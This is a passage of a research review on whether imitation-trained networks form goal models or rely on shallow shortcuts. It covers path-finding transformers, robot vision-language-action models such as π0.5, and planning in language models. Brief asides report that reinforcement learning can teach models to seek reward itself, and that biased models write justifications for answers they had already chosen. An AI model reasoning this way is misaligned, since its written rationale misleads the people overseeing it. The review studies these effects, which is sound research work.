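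Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that training on more path-stars of the same kind won't remove the cheat, because it fits any number of them. Frydenlund noticed that hardly any map in the original data would appear with two different goals, so a network could recognise an example from almost any combination of its numbers and recall the first step. Repeating a map with a different goal makes this unreliable, because the same map then has more than one right answer. On maps with two paths, adding these repeats raised the share of successful runs from 36% to 100% for a network that reads its whole input at once. Left-to-right transformers overfitted less but still didn't learn the task.

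Variety in the distance to the goal seems to matter more. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) trained a transformer on graphs in which every look-ahead distance up to 12 steps was equally common. The transformer found the path almost perfectly at all of those distances and on other kinds of graph. It also succeeded at distances of 13 and 14 steps, but not beyond.

Even after training on a very large and varied set of routes, a network can handle familiar driving well but recover less well from turns it would not have chosen. Teoh and colleagues trained an ordinary transformer on 91 million random drives through Manhattan. Its next turn was legal in 100% of tests, and 97% of its routes between new pairs of places were valid. When the researchers replaced three-quarters of its turns with random legal ones, the share of valid routes fell to 85%, compared with 95% for networks trained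 with multi-token or next-latent prediction and tested the same way.

### How deep a plan can a model find unaided?

Since practice on short routes makes longer ones learnable, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, tested how far networks get without it. They trained each network on star graphs with a single path length and had it output only the first node. The network could not copy earlier steps or write out reasoning, so it had to do all the planning in a single pass, which they call latent planning. They counted a network as capable of latent planning at a given depth if it reliably beat chance with at least one of the path counts tested.

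A small transformer trained from scratch handled paths of three nodes but failed abruptly at four, and adding layers did not help. The shortest paths that Bachmann and Nagarajan tried had four nodes, which may explain why they saw only failure. Larger language models got somewhat further. After training on the task, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached a depth of five. GPT-5.4, which could not be trained on the task, reached seven with worked examples in its prompt and hidden reasoning turned off.

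Language models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing, but models trained on five steps could handle up to eight. They could evidently carry out longer plans than they could discover. When they failed on longer paths, they often output a node on the correct path but not the first one, as if they had worked backwards from the goal and stopped too early. In the small transformer, attention was also concentrated on the correct path and moved backwards from the goal layer by layer.

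The number of layers probably doesn't explain these limits, because a transformer can search faster than one node per layer. If one layer records what lies within two steps of every node, the next can combine those records to cover four steps, and the one after that eight. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, proved that a transformer with *k* layers can look ahead 1 + 2^(*k*−3) steps this way, for *k* ≥ 3. With eight layers, that is 33 steps, whereas Xu and colleagues' eight-layer transformer learned to look ahead only three. Ma and Sojoudi's network is idealised, but the gap suggests that the main obstacle is learning the method.

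These results show what networks learn from one narrow task, so they don't establish a limit on what leading models can do when they reason in writing. Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the path backwards from the goal before answering. After only 20 training updates, the models solved graphs that needed 20 steps of look-ahead, the most tested.

Models that reason in writing may not plan the whole solution before they start. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) trained probes to predict upcoming tokens from a model's internal activity while it wrote out its reasoning. For the next two tokens, the right token was among the probe's top five guesses more than half the time. Accuracy generally fell for tokens further ahead, except in tasks whose reasoning follows a regular pattern.

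Written reasoning also changes what a network can learn by copying. Ma and Sojoudi proved that a two-layer transformer can learn depth-first search from suitably chosen written examples and then use it on new graphs. Each step in those examples either moves to a neighbour that the search hasn't visited or goes back to the previous node. The graph and the text so far determine which moves are allowed, so the network can imitate the search with simple rules and still reach the goal.

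## What do imitation-trained robots do when the target moves?

Many robots that learn from demonstrations receive their goal in words, much as the path-finding networks received theirs as a node number. For example, a robot told to put the soup in the basket has to find the soup in its camera images. Researchers can move the soup to test whether the robot reaches for the soup itself or for its usual place, since both produce the same movement when the soup is where it was in the demonstrations.

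Most of the robots in these experiments run on vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Such a network usually starts as a vision-language model, which has learned to connect pictures with text and can, for example, find a named object in a photograph. Its developers then train it by behaviour cloning to reproduce the movements in recorded robot demonstrations, given the images and the instruction. Two well-studied models of this kind are Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7.

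### Braking because the brake light is on

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives an early account of what can go wrong. It describes a hypothetical network that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well in the recordings, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. On the road it never starts braking, because the light comes on only after somebody brakes. A network trained with the dashboard hidden has to learn to brake when a pedestrian is in front of the car, and it drives well.

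De Haan and colleagues define the problem as a failure to identify the true causes of the demonstrator's actions. A sign of this failure is that the imitator performs worse when given extra information. They produced this effect in the video game Pong by printing the previous action on the screen. The network that saw the printed action predicted unseen demonstrations better than the network that didn't, but scored fewer points when it played. They also cite a simulated driving experiment in which a network that saw the car's past positions predicted the demonstrator better but had nearly twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38). *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses a widespread version of the problem, in which the imitator mostly repeats its own last action.

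### High scores without the instruction

If a scene always goes with the same task, an imitator doesn't need to be told the task. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language-action model with the instructions hidden. It succeeded 44.6% of the time on 24 tabletop tasks, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of model trained with instructions.

They repeated this on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks in four groups. In three of the groups, each scene has one task, and the model without instructions succeeded 86% to 99.6% of the time. In the fourth group, Goal, ten tasks share a scene. The model without instructions succeeded 9.8% of the time there, about the rate expected from picking a task at random, while the model with instructions succeeded 97.4% of the time.

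As in path-finding, ignoring the goal raises the training penalty only when the right action depends on the goal. In a scene with only one task, the image is enough to determine the right action, so the network can ignore the instruction without raising the penalty.

A model trained with instructions can still depend on them. When Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, gave π0.5 an unrelated sentence, its success on LIBERO's Object group fell from 98.2% to 64.9%. When they replaced only the nouns with random ones, it still succeeded 96.6% of the time. The model needed something that looked like its usual instructions, but hardly needed the name of the object.

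Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *LIBERO-PRO* that high LIBERO scores come from rote memorisation, because the test tasks are the training tasks with tiny changes in the starting positions. They made larger changes and tested π0.5, its predecessor π0, and another model, OpenVLA. All three succeed on over 90% of the standard tasks, but many of the changes reduced success to zero or close to it. With objects in new positions in the Goal group, π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time and the other two never did. In one test the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing, and the robot still reached for where the bottle had been and closed its gripper on air.

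Some of the LIBERO-PRO results need correcting. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* that the released code took the instruction from a file name. In tests with a changed request, the models therefore received the old instruction but were scored on the new task. With that fixed, π0.5 succeeded in 11% to 53% of these tests, depending on the group. In the group where it succeeded in 11%, a simple program that knew every object's position succeeded in 90 of 100 attempts, so those tasks were possible. The fault didn't affect the tests with moved objects, where π0.5 succeeded between 9.4% and 46.6% of the time and GR00T N1.7 almost never did.

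### Where does the arm go?

A success rate doesn't show where a failed reach was heading. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, recorded where the gripper first closed, for six models on five tasks from LIBERO's Object group. They made two separate changes. In one, they swapped the requested object with another and kept the instruction. In the other, they left the scene alone and requested a different object, choosing scenes in which that object was not where it had stood in its own demonstrations. Together the changes separate three things a model might do:

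| The model goes to | When the requested object has moved | When the request has changed |
|---|---|---|
| The scene's usual target | The object's old place | The usual target's place |
| The requested object's old place | The object's old place | The newly requested object's old place |
| The requested object | The object | The newly requested object |

These are the results, as percentages of 100 or 200 attempts per model. In the remaining attempts the gripper closed somewhere else.

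| Model | Object moved: reached it | Object moved: went to its old place | Request changed: went to the usual target's place | Request changed: went to the requested object's old place | Request changed: reached the requested object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 0 | 100 | 83.5 | 15 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 0 | 99.5 | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0 |
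| π0 | 0 | 98.5 | 0 | 98.5 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 21 | 60.5 | 18 | 78.5 | 1 |

The first three models mostly follow the scene, which Zhang and colleagues call a scene shortcut. The other three respond to the instruction, but mostly by going to the named object's old location. For example, when asked for the butter, π0 goes to where the butter used to be. They call this an instruction shortcut. A test that only checked whether the instruction changed the robot's behaviour would not detect the instruction shortcut.

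Jiang and colleagues got a different result for π0.5. When they requested another object in the scene, it went for the scene's usual target in 86.5% of simulated attempts and 80.8% of attempts on a real robot. The choice of scenes may explain part of the disagreement. The tasks in LIBERO's Object group keep their targets in just two places, so the requested object's old place is often also the usual target's place, and then both shortcuts lead to the same object. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because when the two places differed, a robot heading for the requested object's old place should have gone for a third object, and their π0.5 hardly ever did. Which shortcut a model uses may well depend on details of its training and the test.

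Neither shortcut simply replays a fixed movement. When Chen and colleagues shifted the target by 10 centimetres, π0.5 followed it in 25 of 30 attempts. When they put a different object in the target's usual place and shifted it by the same distance, the arm followed the wrong object in all nine attempts. The arm uses vision continuously to adjust its movement, as a fielder does with the gaze heuristic, but these adjustments don't establish what its goal is.

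### Two pathways in π0.5

When π0.5 reaches for an object's old place, it may have failed to find the object in the image, or it may have found the object but still reached for the old place. Zhang and colleagues first looked at attention inside the network. In π0.5, the object's name attended to the moved object about six times as strongly as to an average part of the image. In π0, it attended to the moved object slightly less than to an average part. So π0.5 seems to locate the object even when the arm goes elsewhere.

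Attention alone doesn't show what controls the arm, so they also blocked connections inside the network. The instruction can affect the movement through two pathways. In the grounding pathway, the instruction feeds into the parts of the network that process the image, which then feed into the parts that produce the movement. In the direct pathway, the instruction feeds straight into the parts that produce the movement. Masking a pathway blocks it while leaving the other intact.

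For this test, the researchers used a stricter count that excluded successful reaches in two of the five tasks. In those two, the object had been moved to where other tasks keep their targets, so the robot could have reached it by repeating a movement learned from those other tasks. The table gives results out of 200 attempts.

| | Reached the moved object | Went to its old place | Reached the object in the familiar scene |
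|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing masked | 29 | 119 | 200 |
| Grounding pathway masked | 0 | 112 | not tested |
| Direct pathway masked | 64 | 61 | 199 |
| Both masked | 4 | 86 | not tested |

Masking the grounding pathway alone cut the number of reaches from 29 to 0, so the robot was clearly using it. The direct pathway steered the robot towards the old place instead. Masking the direct pathway produced extra reaches, but nearly all of them disappeared when both pathways were masked, so they also depended on grounding. This conflict resembles one in Leela's network, where a preference for safe moves can override a winning move the network has already found.

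Masking a pathway does not seem to break the network. In the familiar scene, π0.5 still reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts with the direct pathway masked, and a repeat of the experiment with the grounding pathway masked gave 213 of 250. Either pathway is usually enough when the object is in its usual place.

A further experiment suggests that the direct pathway carries the old location of the object named in the instruction. Zhang and colleagues moved the orange juice and gave the direct pathway the instruction for a second object, while the image-processing parts still received the instruction for the juice. The arm went to the second object's old place in 16 of 50 attempts. It never went there when the direct pathway received the juice instruction or nothing.

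In the same analysis, masking either pathway never got π0 to reach the moved object. Two models can therefore return to the old place for different reasons. The reason also varies between objects in π0.5, where the name "BBQ sauce" did not pick out the sauce in the image.

Zhang and colleagues then used the two pathways to steer π0.5 without retraining it. The model produces a movement by starting from random numbers and adjusting them in small steps, each in a direction *v* that it predicts. The researchers replaced *v* with

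v + 5v_g − v_d,

where v_g is the difference that the object names make through the grounding pathway, and v_d is the difference that the direct pathway makes. With objects moved in all ten tasks of the Object group, π0.5 reached the target in 52.6% of attempts instead of 22.0%, and completed the task in 40.8% instead of 16.6%. On the standard tasks its success fell only from 96.7% to 95.2%.

These gains must have come from something the network had already learned, because the method adds no information about where the object is. An ordinary test of π0.5 therefore underestimates how well it tracks the target. But the tracking is still weak. In another group of tasks, with the target more than 30 centimetres from its old position, π0.5 reached it in 24% of attempts without the adjustment and 50% with it. Replacing v_g with a push in the true direction of the target raised the rate to 81%.

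### Counting seconds instead of repetitions

A robot can also be wrong about how much of its task is left. Zhang and An (2026), in *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?*, tested a version of π0.5 with a memory for earlier camera images. In one task, the robot must pick up a cube and put it on a target a given number of times, up to five, then press a button. The repetitions look much alike, so the robot has to remember how many it has done. Its memory holds 32 timestamped images spread evenly over the attempt.

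The researchers made the robot stand still for five seconds, twice per attempt. Nothing in the scene changed, but the robot's successes fell from 47 of 50 attempts to 16. In almost every failure, it pressed the button too early. It failed all 34 attempts that required more than one repetition, but succeeded in all 16 that required only one, because the first natural moment to press was the right one.

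The pauses lowered the success rate because they entered the robot's memory. When the robot paused just as before but the researchers kept the pause out of its memory, the number of successful attempts returned to within three of the original. They called the failure "phantom progress" because the robot acts as if it had done more than it has.

If the robot relies on elapsed time instead of counting, changing only the time stamps should also cause mistakes, with larger stamps making it press too early and smaller ones making it press too late. The results matched this prediction. When the researchers multiplied every stamp by 1.5, without any pause, success fell to 18 of 50, and every failure was an early press. When they multiplied the stamps by 0.5, the robot did extra repetitions.

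Training on the demonstrations had never penalised this cue, because the demonstrator works at a steady pace and almost never stands idle. In the recordings, elapsed time alone gives the right number of completed repetitions 89% of the time. A similar comparison on recordings of people steering real robots gave over 92% for regular demonstrations with three repetitions. A network that counts seconds would get a higher penalty than one that counts cubes only on a recording with a pause, just as the two predictors in the corridor would differ only if the balls were swapped.

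Zhang and An trained a model without time stamps, but pauses still cut its success to 21 of 50. The model's memory samples images evenly over time, so images from the pause take up places in it, and the number of images still reflects how long the attempt has lasted. Adding pauses to the training data did not help either, because the model then counted badly even when nothing interrupted it. Keeping only one image from any stretch in which the scene returned to an earlier state recovered at least half of the lost success without retraining. However, the method relied on information from the simulator that a real robot would have to get from its sensors.

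Some robots with a memory avoid this mistake. Interruptions hardly affected models that record the completion of each sub-goal, such as "cube placed", although one of these models counted less accurately to begin with. The researchers ran all of these tests in simulation and scripted the interruptions.

### Which training data produce target-following?

Robots can learn to follow a moved target if their demonstrations make the old place a bad guess. Chen and colleagues recorded 400 demonstrations on a real robot arm, either all in one layout or spread over four layouts in which the same instruction required different reaches. They then tested positions that were in neither set. The arm trained on one layout succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts and the arm trained on four in 30 of 40. The number rose to 35 when each training update also paired two demonstrations with the same instruction in different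 scenes, using the penalty

L(s, ℓ, a) + L(s′, ℓ, a′),

where *s* and *s′* are the two scenes, ℓ is the shared instruction, and *a* and *a′* are the two correct actions. No rule that looks only at the instruction can do well on both terms.

The variety of the data mattered much more than the amount. As Chen and colleagues increased the training data from a quarter of the original LIBERO demonstrations to all of them, success with moved objects or changed requests stayed at least 34 percentage points below success on familiar tasks.

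Varied demonstrations help only if the network can distinguish scenes that require different actions. In an early attempt, the researchers made extra demonstrations by mirroring scenes from front to back. This changed the correct movement but left the main landmarks in much the same parts of the image, and success on familiar tasks fell from 94% to 24%. Mirroring from left to right, or shifting the objects as well, avoided this drop.

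The improvement was also selective. In one group of tasks, every instruction in the extra data was about a bowl, while the position of the destination varied. After this training, π0.5 mostly stopped carrying the bowl to the old destination when the instruction named a new one (3 of 30 attempts, compared with 29 before). But when the instruction named an object other than the bowl, it still picked up the bowl. It had learned only the distinction that the demonstrations required, as the shallow-heuristic hypothesis predicts. This doesn't rule out a goal model, though, because a network can only learn to track the aspects of a goal that vary in its data.

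Training before the LIBERO tasks also matters. π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 all learned from the same LIBERO demonstrations, yet only π0.5 reached moved objects. Zhang and colleagues found that the models already differed before this training. The general-purpose version of π0.5 could still match names to moved objects about as well as the vision-language model it came from, while the other two had lost this ability during their first robot training. Zhou and colleagues attribute π0.5's success to its larger architecture and more diverse data, but nobody has varied these one at a time.

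Newer models aren't always better at this. In *Correcting Where, Preserving How*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models on new combinations of familiar objects, destinations and scenes, and on some unfamiliar objects. π0.5 succeeded in 39.0% of these tests, the more recent X-VLA in 20.6%, and GR00T N1.7 in 13.0%, though all three succeed on at least 94% of the original tasks. None of these studies tested π0.5's successor, *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026).

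### Is following an object the same as having a goal model?

π0.5's grounding pathway has some of the features of a goal model. It carries the position of the object that the instruction names, the position changes when the object moves, and the arm's movement depends on it. In these respects it resembles the channels that track the cheese in the maze network.

But the demonstrator wanted the soup in the basket, and the soup's location is only one of the facts that matter to that outcome. A goal model should also help when the usual means won't work, for instance when a box blocks the soup and has to be moved first. The tests with moved objects required only a familiar grasp in an unfamiliar place, which a network could manage with the rule "move the hand towards whatever the instruction names, then close it". This rule uses the goal without working out a route to it.

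New combinations of steps are harder, and π0.5 often fails at them. In one case Chen and colleagues describe, the instruction asked for two objects that had not appeared together in a demonstration. The arm carried out a whole segment of one familiar task and then began a segment of another.

Picking up an object arguably doesn't require anything more elaborate, because a learned skill can do the rest once the network has located the object. The work on new combinations gives this some support. When a separate program guided the arm to the right object and then handed back control, the original network could usually grasp it, and success rose by up to 56.8 percentage points in simulation and 75 on a real robot. Choosing where to act therefore seems separate from controlling how to act, with the object's position linking the two.

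On that view, π0.5 has a narrow goal variable, which represents the object to reach for rather than the outcome the demonstrator wanted. It also gets the goal from the instruction. None of these robots had to infer a goal from someone's actions, as a person must when watching a cook open an empty salt jar.

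## Do language models represent goals when they act or write?

A language model may be given a goal or have to infer one. When a user states a goal for it to pursue, much as an instruction tells a robot what to fetch, the model only has to use what it has read. But to predict what a character or author will do next when the text never says what they want, the model has to infer their goal from their behaviour, as in goal-based prediction.

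### A goal stated in the prompt

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied whether a language model represents goals when it acts. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, find its way through grids of open squares and walls to a goal square. The model received the whole grid as text, wrote out some reasoning, and then chose one step at a time. After learning to predict text, it had also been trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards good results and can teach a model to seek the reward itself, so its behaviour can't show what imitation alone produces.

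In grids 7 squares wide, 97% of the model's steps were on a shortest route to the goal, compared with 79% in grids 15 squares wide. Walls made a bigger difference, with the share falling from 100% in open grids to 67% in the most maze-like ones.

Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no statistically significant difference. The model therefore has no strong habit of heading for one part of the grid, unlike the cheese-seeking network, which headed for the top right corner. But the rule "step towards the goal unless a wall is in the way" would also pass these tests, since it works equally well in any orientation. Both this rule and a planner that makes mistakes on difficult routes would do well in open grids and badly in mazes.

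That rule is less useful when the model has to fetch something first. In one set of grids, the model needed a key to open a locked door in its way. It fetched the key and reached the goal in every run, and about 99% of its steps were optimal. The researchers then removed the door but left the key. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal steps were towards it. In a third set, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model collected this key in 67% of runs, and it reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grids without a key (71.4% vs 75.5%).

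Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt. The association can't fully explain the model's behaviour, because the model left the key alone in 83% of runs without a door. Non-optimal steps were also rare in those grids (about 3% of the total), and some would have led towards the key by chance. The model's behaviour mostly depended on whether the key was useful, though a shallow heuristic occasionally interfered. However, the prompt explained what keys and doors do, so the model didn't have to work out that a key could help it reach its goal.

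### A blurred map and a short plan

The researchers also trained probes on the model's activity just before it began reasoning and just after it finished. Before reasoning, a probe correctly identified a square's contents about 70% of the time. It nearly always labelled the goal's square correctly, but it often labelled neighbouring squares as the goal too. Its best single guess at the goal's location was less than two steps off on average, even in the largest grids. It identified walls less reliably. The model's activity therefore contains at least a rough map that includes the goal's location.

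Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% after, compared with 25% for random guessing. For sequences of five or more moves, it did better before reasoning, when it got the first five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline, though. Routes often continue in one direction, so a probe that detected only the direction of the goal would beat it.

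Accuracy in reading the map fell from 75% to 60% after the model reasoned. Arghal and colleagues think reasoning shifts the model's activity away from the surroundings and towards the next move.

To test whether the model acts on its map, the researchers worked out the best moves on the grid that the probe had decoded. On average, 58% of the steps that were wrong in the real grid would have been right in the decoded one, so many mistakes may come from an inaccurate map rather than from ignoring the goal. In the most maze-like grids, however, the share was only 37%.

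Activation patching gave less support. The researchers inserted activity from grids where the goal or the agent was in a different place. Patching a single layer at the positions the probes had read did not change the model's moves. The moves changed only when they patched all layers at once, at either the grid's tokens or the token just before the move. Replacing all the activity at the grid's tokens is almost the same as showing the model another grid, so it can't show where the model stores the goal or how it uses it.

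*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a similar mismatch. A probe on an agent's activity during reasoning predicted how strongly the agent favoured one action over the others, with a correlation of 0.77. But shifting that activity towards a chosen action produced the action in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random shift. Other interventions might work, so neither study shows that the information probes can read is irrelevant.

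### What characters believe, and what they want

Andreas argues that models infer writers' beliefs and desires, which suggests that they should do the same for characters. Researchers have traced in much more detail how models track beliefs than how they track goals.

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct stories in which two characters each fill a container. For example, Bob fills one with beer, then Carla fills another with coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes is in hers. They found that the model labels each character, container and drink by its order of appearance. It uses the labels for Carla and her container to find the label "second drink", then uses that label to find the word "coffee".

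They tested this with a story in which the order was reversed and the drinks were new, so the correct answer was "tea", the first drink. They copied the model's activity at the end of this story's prompt into its run on the original story. In layers 34 to 52, this changed the answer from "coffee" to "beer", which is wrong for both stories but is the first drink in the original. The copied activity must therefore have carried the label rather than the word. After layer 56, the same replacement gave "tea", because the model had already looked up the word.

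When a story says that one character can see the other, the model uses a further lookup to add what that character saw. If neither can see the other, the model should answer "unknown" when asked about the other's container. Inserting activity from a sentence saying that the character can see the other into the model changed its answer from "unknown" to the name of the drink.

The same labels work for any names and drinks, so this is a general procedure and strong evidence that the model doesn't answer only from surface associations. But the model only has to track who did or saw what. The stories give Bob and Carla no aims, and the model never has to predict what either would do because of a belief.

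Beliefs may also be less stable in other settings. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, researchers have changed two smaller models' performance on false-belief tasks by steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to a model's activity. Steering also changed performance on tasks for which they had not trained the probe. But the models' representations of other people's beliefs also shifted with irrelevant details of the prompt.

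Work on desires and intentions has mostly shown less about how models use them. *CoSToM* (2026) looks in a model's internal activity for the beliefs, desires and intentions of people in a dialogue. It inserts activity from a model that has read the dialogue into a second copy of that model, which then answers questions about those people. As with a probe, a correct answer doesn't show that the first copy itself had worked out the desire, or that the desire would affect how it continued the dialogue.

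A language model can pass a behavioural test of goal recognition with either a model of the goal or a shallow heuristic. In one example from *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026), an agent stacks block A on block S and then block C on A. Given a list of possible goals, the model picks the one that includes C on A and A on S. It could do this by working out what the actions would achieve, or simply by matching the letters in the actions to those in the listed goals.

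The best causal evidence that models represent an inferred purpose comes from work on what users want. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) studied messages whose writers wanted recognition but often got unsolicited feedback from a model. The model respected the writer's intention 65% of the time, and steering its activations raised this to 98% on the same 60 messages. The model therefore had a representation related to the intention that could affect its replies. But steering failed at the layer where a probe detected the intention best, and worked only with a different type of direction at a later layer. That direction may partly represent "don't give feedback" rather than "this person wants recognition".

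### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Rhyming couplets are a convenient test of whether a model looks ahead, because a writer who wants a line to end in a particular word has to lead up to it. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) describes how researchers at Anthropic used them in 2025 to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The researchers had trained a second network to split the model's activity into features, which are patterns that each tend to respond to one concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

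When the researchers suppressed those features and added one for "green", the final word changed, but only if they intervened at the line break. In a sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for a new word made the line end in that word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

The planned word also affected the words before it. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) report in *What's the plan?* that suppressing "rabbit" changed "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" to "His hunger was a powerful habit", which removed the comparison as well as the word.

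Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count a model as planning only if its internal representation of a later word causes it both to write that word and to write something beforehand that prepares for it. After "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and that representation may later cause it to write "Austin". But the model can write "is" without using the representation, so this case would meet only the first condition.

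They found both effects over a very short distance. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose "an" before it writes "accountant". The largest Qwen-3 model they analysed in detail, with 14 billion parameters, usually chose correctly, while the smallest models always wrote "a". Switching off features for "accountant" made "an" less likely, and strengthening them corrected many failures, even in medium-sized models.

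The same family of models mostly wrote couplets without planning the rhyme. Near the end of the second line, a model copied the sound it needed from the first line. In the larger models, changing the sound at the end of the first line often changed the rhyme, but the words before the rhyme did not make the new one easier to reach.

Maar and colleagues found more preparation across 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To turn a rhyme with "sick" into a rhyme with "pain", for example, they added

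1.5 × (average activity for lines ending like "pain" − average activity for lines ending like "sick")

at one position near the end of the first line. They then took the second line the model had written, removed its last word, and had the model fill the gap without seeing the first line. The models chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the line must have contained some preparation for it. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and the steering in place for their test, which may have hidden a small contribution from the other words.

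A model could write a rhyming couplet without choosing the final word in advance. Throughout the second line, it could look back at the first line's last word, such as "pain", and favour phrases that often end with that sound. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) found that most models keep relying on the first line's last word. Probes could detect the coming rhyme from activity at the line break in the largest models of three families. But when the researchers replaced that activity with activity from a couplet with another rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme, in up to 63% of its lines. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never did. In Gemma, five attention heads carried most of the information from the rhyming word to the line break.

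Jacopin made a similar replacement in models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. The rhyme changed in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Adding features for a new word at the line break usually made that word the first in the line and left the rhyme unchanged. Jacopin takes this as a limit on where the Anthropic result applies, not a refutation of it. Size alone can't explain the differences, since Llama-3.1-70B is larger than Gemma-3-27B.

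The "rabbit" features resemble a small goal model. But they represent the last word of a line, which the model can choose to rhyme with the line before without inferring what any particular poet is trying to achieve. A character's aim is also harder to trace than a planned rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a hidden goal may affect a model's behaviour without producing any single word for researchers to work backwards from.

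### How far ahead, and along how many routes?

Models seem to look further ahead when the task requires it. In ordinary text, Ma and Rui's probes predicted the word eight tokens ahead no better than a guess based on word frequencies.

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, compared tasks directly by training small transformers on an artificial grammar and on path-finding. They compressed the network's activity into a limited set of codes. For each pair of codes, A for the activity before the first output and B for the state that produces a later token, they calculated the mutual information

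I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))].

Mutual information measures how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about the other, and it is zero if they are independent. In the grammar task, it fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. In the path-finding task, it stayed high for later steps. On routes with two intermediate nodes, the early activity contained more information about the second node than about the first, as if the network had worked backwards from the goal.

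Each path-finding problem had two correct routes and one decoy. When the network gave one correct route, its early activity contained 7.6 times as much information about the other correct route as about the decoy. On longer routes, the ratio fell to about 1.5. The network therefore retained some information about a correct route it didn't use, though this doesn't show that it compared the two.

These are statistical associations, and the researchers did not intervene to test whether the information affected the route. The goal was also the same numbered node in every problem, so these networks, like Leela's, did not have to infer it.

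### Goals written down

A model that reasons in writing can keep a goal in its text. Suppose an agent facing the locked door writes, "I need the key first." That sentence becomes part of the input for every later token. The model can then produce the right moves with a simple rule, such as moving towards the key after text about needing it, even if nothing in the network keeps track of the goal from one step to the next.

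If *s* is the situation, *r* is a piece of written reasoning and *a* is an action, then

P(a | s) = Σ_r P(r | s) P(a | s, r).

P(r | s) is the probability that the model writes reasoning r in situation s, and P(a | s, r) is the probability that it then takes action a. Shallow heuristics could produce both. If changing the goal in the written reasoning changes the actions to match, the text serves as a goal model for the whole system. A network that looks shallow one token at a time can then be part of a system that pursues a goal over many steps, just as simple rules can carry out a graph search when the network writes down each move.

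This works only if the model writes down what later steps will need. Arghal and colleagues also tested models on grids in which most squares were hidden until the agent came near. GPT-OSS-20B walked into walls, retraced its steps and headed for dead ends it had already seen. Its reasoning was almost entirely about the next step from its current square, and giving it a record of its earlier reasoning did not help. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a leading model in 2025, avoided the walls but otherwise made the same mistakes. In these informal trials, the models didn't organise their search around the goal, even though it was in the prompt throughout.

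The reasoning may also follow from a choice the model has already made. Maar and colleagues point to experiments in which researchers biased models towards a wrong answer, and the models often wrote a justification for it. In those cases, the aim or argument in the text did not lead the model to its answer.

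## Which observations would tell heuristics from goals?

Heuristics and a goal model can predict the same actions in familiar situations, so a useful test has to change something that matters to only one of them. Researchers can do this in six main ways:

| Test | If the network relies on heuristics | If the network has a goal model |
|---|---|---|
| Move the goal | It predicts the old movements, or movements to the old place | It predicts movements to the new place |
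| Make the outcome worthless | It predicts the same actions as before | It predicts that the demonstrator will stop |
| Block the usual route | It predicts the usual route, or something useless | It predicts another way to the same outcome |
| Remove or fake a correlated cue | Its predictions follow the cue | Its predictions follow the goal |
| Insert an event that changes nothing relevant | Its predictions may change | Its predictions stay the same |
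| Swap a suspected goal variable inside the network | Little changes, or a few unrelated actions do | Actions in many situations change to suit the new goal |

Swapping the balls in the corridor and moving a robot's target are examples of the first test. The useless key in the grid is a misleading cue, and pausing a robot inserts an irrelevant event. Some heuristics pass some of these tests. For example, "move the hand towards whatever the instruction names" works when the target moves but not when a box blocks the way. A network therefore has to pass several different tests before a goal model becomes the better explanation.

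An imitator should predict what its demonstrator would do after the change, even when another action would serve the goal better. If somebody empties the salt jar while the cook is out of the room, she will still reach for it when she returns. A good goal-based predictor and a simple heuristic would both predict this. The change can distinguish the hypotheses only if the demonstrator knows about it too.

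### Making the outcome worthless

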